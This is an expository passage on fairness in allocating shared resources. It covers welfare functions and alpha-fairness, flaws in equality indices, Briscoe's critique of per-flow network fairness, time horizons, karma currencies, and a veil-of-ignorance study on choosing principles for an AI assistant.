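An operator who knows these costs can justify the sum, for example when all the producers have identical rooftop panels and the same tariff. An operator who can tell only which producer is hardest hit has grounds for max-min. The product suits an operator who can't check the costs at all, because the costs don't affect its result. It measures each producer's outcome against selling nothing. Hall and colleagues recommend that designers state in the specification which comparisons they assumed, so that others can dispute them.

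None of these cases singles out alpha-fairness at α = 0.5 or α = 2. Those values require benefits to be measured in a common unit from a common zero, and with that information every α gives a consistent ranking. Better measurement can therefore make more values of α usable, but it can't determine which one to use.

Designers sometimes put costs in a common unit by dividing each person's cost by its range across the available options. Hall and colleagues give an example in which this makes the choice between two options depend on a third. Option X costs two people 2 and 4, option Y costs them 4 and 2, and a third option costs them 3 each. Both ranges are 2, so X and Y tie. If the third option's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. X then totals 2/3 + 4/6 = 1.33 and Y totals 4/3 + 2/6 = 1.67, so X wins with the lower cost, although neither X nor Y has changed. Somebody who wanted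 X could therefore secure it by altering an option that nobody intends to use.

An equality index is no substitute for a welfare function either. As shown earlier, Jain's index ranks losses of 1 and 2 below losses of 3 and 3 (0.9 against 1), so maximising it can leave everyone worse off. The Gini index, which is lower when losses are more equal, has the same flaw, at 1/6 for the first pair and 0 for the second. When both levels and differences are comparable, a designer can safely include inequality by minimising the average loss multiplied by 1 plus the Gini index. This gives 1.75 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so the better outcome has the lower score.

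### Who counts as a party

Internet engineers have usually shared capacity between *flows*, which are streams of data between two programs. Briscoe (2007) attacked this practice in *Flow Rate Fairness*, comparing it to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets.

Suppose ten users with one flow each share a link that carries 100 megabits a second, so each gets 10. One user then opens ten more flows. The link now carries 20 flows at 5 megabits each, which gives that user 55 megabits and each of the others 5. The allocation is still max-min fair between flows, and Jain's index calculated over flows is still 1.

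The network can't reliably identify which flows belong to the same user. Briscoe describes how three pairs of computers could relay parts of each other's data, so that three flows look like nine. If n pairs cooperate this way, a pair that doesn't take part gets only about 1/n as much capacity as each of them.

Briscoe proposes instead to hold each customer responsible for the congestion they cause. If two customers send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a line that carries 450, a tenth of the data is lost. Over half a second, the first customer accounts for 10 kilobits of the loss and the second for 15. Splitting the second customer's data into three flows doesn't help, because each flow accounts for 5 kilobits and the total is still 15. An Internet provider could then limit the congestion that each customer causes in a month.

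Briscoe published these arguments in an Internet-Draft, a working document that expired without becoming a standard. The criticism of per-flow fairness is stronger than the case for its replacement. A rule that anyone can evade by opening more connections fails on any view of fairness. Briscoe's alternative lets customers cause as much congestion as they have paid for, which favours people with more money. Briscoe accepts that smaller communities may want other rules. For example, a university could buy capacity at the market rate and share it equally among its students.

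Groups of people can exploit the same weakness by splitting. If a nurse's time is divided equally between two villages and one registers as two separate hamlets, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. Merging groups can hide neglect. For example, a scheduler can guarantee a minimum for all background work combined while one thread gets nothing.

Weighting each group by its number of members removes the advantage of splitting. Consider the clinic with 95 morning patients and five shift workers under proportional fairness:

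| How the designer counts | Share of sessions in the evening | Average weekly total |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately, or groups weighted by headcount | 1 in 20 | 92.75 |
| Two groups with equal weight | 1 in 2 | 72.5 |
| The same, after the shift workers register as two groups | 2 in 3 | 65 |

With headcount weights, the shift workers' two groups would have a combined weight of five, the same as before. Hall and colleagues note that the weights can also reflect investment or priority rights. But very small groups get little under headcount weights. The only shift worker among 1,000 patients would get an evening session once in 1,000 weeks, or about every 19 years. A designer who wants to prevent such waits has to add a separate limit.

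### Groups nobody has named

A rule that is fair between the listed groups can still starve people who share a need but aren't listed as a group. Suppose the clinic's patients come from five villages, each with 19 morning patients and one shift worker, and the designer treats each village as a party. A morning session gives every village 19 units and an evening session gives every village 10, so the rule chooses a morning session every week, whatever the value of α. The five shift workers get nothing, even though Jain's index across villages is 1, its maximum.

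Treating each patient as a party would solve this case only if the clinic records who can attend in the morning. Training on the worst-served cases, as Hashimoto and colleagues did, needs no list of groups, although it can treat noisy data as a neglected minority. Limiting each person's wait needs no such list either, but it does require a way to tell that a shift worker who never comes to the morning session is still waiting.

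### A day, a year or a lifetime

Hall and colleagues show how much the period matters with an example in which two people have to do a task every day. Either one person does it alone and bears a burden of 10, or they split it and each bear a burden of 8. If the aim is to minimise the larger burden each day, they should always split the task, and after two days each has borne 16. If the aim is to minimise the larger total over both days, they should take turns, which leaves both better off, with a total of 10 each.

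The same thing happened when Hall and colleagues simulated a week of bus service in which an operator divided spare buses between a city and a suburb. Under a daily max-min rule, the suburb got more spare buses on the city's busiest days, because each bus helped the city more, so the city needed fewer to match the suburb's benefit. Under weekly rules, the city got more buses on its busy days and the suburb got more on quieter ones. Over the week, both areas benefited less under the daily rule than under the weekly rules.

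Daily fairness is easier to explain to someone whose lights are out while a neighbour's are on. It also doesn't depend on a promise of later compensation. In the bus simulation, one weekly rule relied on the expected number of quiet days, so a large gap between city and suburb remained when every day was busy. A rule that tracked the benefits each area had actually received closed much of the gap.

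Compensation can also be postponed forever. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, then plan again. Hall and colleagues simulated such a controller for household electricity. Under max-min fairness, its plan gave one household no energy from the grid at first and compensated it later. If every new plan does the same, the household may never be compensated. The controller could avoid this by keeping a running total of the household's shortfall, as a virtual queue does.

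Ignoring the past can be unfair even when each decision looks fair on its own. Briscoe imagines loaves of bread arriving at a refugee camp, where the ten people in the queue share each loaf equally. One person joins every queue, and the other nine are new each time. After 30 deliveries, that person has eaten three loaves, and each of the other 270 people has had a tenth of a loaf.

But counting visits over a long period can also starve a stakeholder. Suppose a nurse has visited one village every week for ten years when a second village joins the programme. A rule that equalises all visits ever made would send the nurse only to the second village for the next ten years. If the rule counted only the past year's visits, the totals would be equal after 26 weeks. Hall and colleagues mention such moving windows as a way to leave out the distant past. But if the second village had been asking for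 visits throughout those ten years, a short window would disregard most of the visits it was owed.

The choice of period can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a new liver and 38 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. The table shows the years lived by the younger patient, then the older.

| Period counted | Liver to the younger patient | Liver to the older patient | Choice under max-min |
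|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years, as in the UK liver score | 5 and 1 | 3 and 5 | Older patient |
| All years from now on | 38 and 1 | 3 and 13 | Older patient |
| Whole life from birth | 68 and 66 | 33 and 78 | Younger patient |

Max-min fairness protects whoever has least, but in this case the person with least depends on whether the years already lived count.

### When people overstate their need

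If a controller gives priority to whoever reports the most urgent need, everyone has a reason to report the maximum. Using measurements instead avoids this. For example, a meter can record how much solar power a household sells. But measurements often miss what matters to people, as health care costs did.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 about rules for making a single choice among at least three outcomes. Suppose such a rule never lets anyone gain by misreporting their preferences, and never picks an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. Then the rule must choose a person at random and do what that person wants, however strongly the others feel.

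Charging money is the usual way round the theorem, but willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Elokda and colleagues propose *karma*, a currency that people can't buy or sell. For access to a motorway's priority lanes, it works as follows:

1. Every driver starts with some karma and bids part of it for a place each day.
2. The highest bidders get the places and pay.
3. The system shares these payments among all drivers, usually equally.

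Drivers who use the lanes today have less karma for later, while those who stay out gain some. This gives drivers a reason to save their bids for days that matter to them.

A two-day example shows why honesty can pay. Each driver has one token, the lanes have room for half the drivers, and each driver's need on a given day is equally likely to be high (H) or low (L). On a day of low need, using the token gains L. The least favourable case for waiting is that everyone else waits too, so only half of them get in tomorrow. A saved token is then worth

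½ × (H + L)/2 = (H + L)/4

This is more than L if H is more than three times L. In that case, the best plan on the first day is to bid only when need is high, whatever the others do.

Karma can also prevent a form of starvation. Elokda and colleagues modelled 9,000 commuters of four types, all with the same average urgency. One type had a constant urgency of 2, while another had an urgency of 9 on one day in eight. Under a summed objective, commuters with constant urgency never got into the priority lanes, because enough others were always in a greater hurry. Under proportional fairness over the long run, they gave up some places at the most popular times but got more at other times. Karma bidding can reach this allocation without commuters having to report how their urgency varies.

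People don't have to bid perfectly to benefit. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited people online and repeatedly paired them at random to bid for a resource. Almost everyone did better than under random allocation. Participants whose bids were on average within one unit of the theoretical best gained the most, and those off by up to three or four units still gained something. A similar system already works in practice at Feeding America, a US network of food banks. Members bid for donated food with an artificial currency, and the network returns the payments in proportion to the number of people each food bank serves. They save much of their currency for times when other donations are scarce.

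The theory's main result assumes a large population, people who plan far ahead, and budgets that balance on average. In practice, a driver can run out of karma on an urgent day. A stable set of bids may not exist. If a few people want something that hardly anyone else wants, they can win it every time for less than their share of the payments and accumulate karma forever. The theory also matches proportional fairness only when users' patterns of need are balanced, which isn't always the case.

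A more basic problem is that karma compares a person's need today only with their own need on other days. When there is one resource and everyone has equal rights, all users get the same average access in the long run. Someone who needs a hospital appointment three times a week therefore gets no more appointments than someone who needs one a month. A designer could give the first person more karma, but would then have to verify the greater need, which karma was meant to avoid. The system also has to verify identities, since a driver with three accounts would collect three shares of the payments.

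In Elokda and colleagues' model, using one currency for several services makes everyone better off because people can trade what they value less for what they value more. But the researchers warn that poorer households might damage their health by accepting colder homes in exchange for faster journeys. Separate currencies would prevent that trade, but someone would have to decide which services to separate.

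### Who chooses the rule

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their position in society. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with UK participants.

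Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different densities. An AI assistant could follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had good fields, or the principle of helping the most disadvantaged. In the veiled half of the conditions, participants chose a principle before learning which field they had, while in the control condition they knew their field first. The other three group members were always computer programs, though only participants in the fourth study knew this.

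The table gives the odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off. For example, a ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72 percent to 28 percent.

| Study | Participants analysed | Odds ratio, veil against control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Described task | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3. Playable game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
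| 4. Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5. Principles labelled only A and B | 196 | No significant effect | |

Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. They also asked participants to choose again for a hypothetical round in a new position. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained from the other principle. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent in the control condition. Participants who chose behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and in the first study those mentions predicted the choice much better than attitudes to risk or political views did.

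The fifth study suggests that wording matters. Participants saw bar charts of the results but no description such as "most disadvantaged", and the veil had no clear effect. The study had fewer than 200 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but the fourth study detected one with a similar number.

A person's choice between two principles is also weak evidence about α. Suppose the assistant can produce harvests of (30, 2) or (20, 6). The first has the higher total, but the second scores higher for every α above about 0.49. Someone who picks the second might favour proportional fairness, max-min fairness or anything between them, although these rules can differ enormously in how much everyone else loses. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more options, including maximising the total subject to a guaranteed minimum, which participants in some earlier experiments preferred.

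Even a perfect experiment would only show what people chose, and a majority can choose wrongly. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can inform the moral question but can't conclusively settle it. Choosing α means deciding how much some people should give up for others, which is a political decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that institutions can turn such decisions into technical targets, and that auditing the target then gives the original choice unearned authority. They want audits to record who selected the objective and which alternatives were considered, and affected communities to have a say before the system is used.

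In an ordinary vote, the 95 morning patients can outvote the five shift workers on α as easily as on the clinic's hours, and they have a motive to do so because they know that a plain sum gives them every session. A veil of ignorance removes that motive in an experiment, but people choosing a rule for a real clinic usually know when they work.
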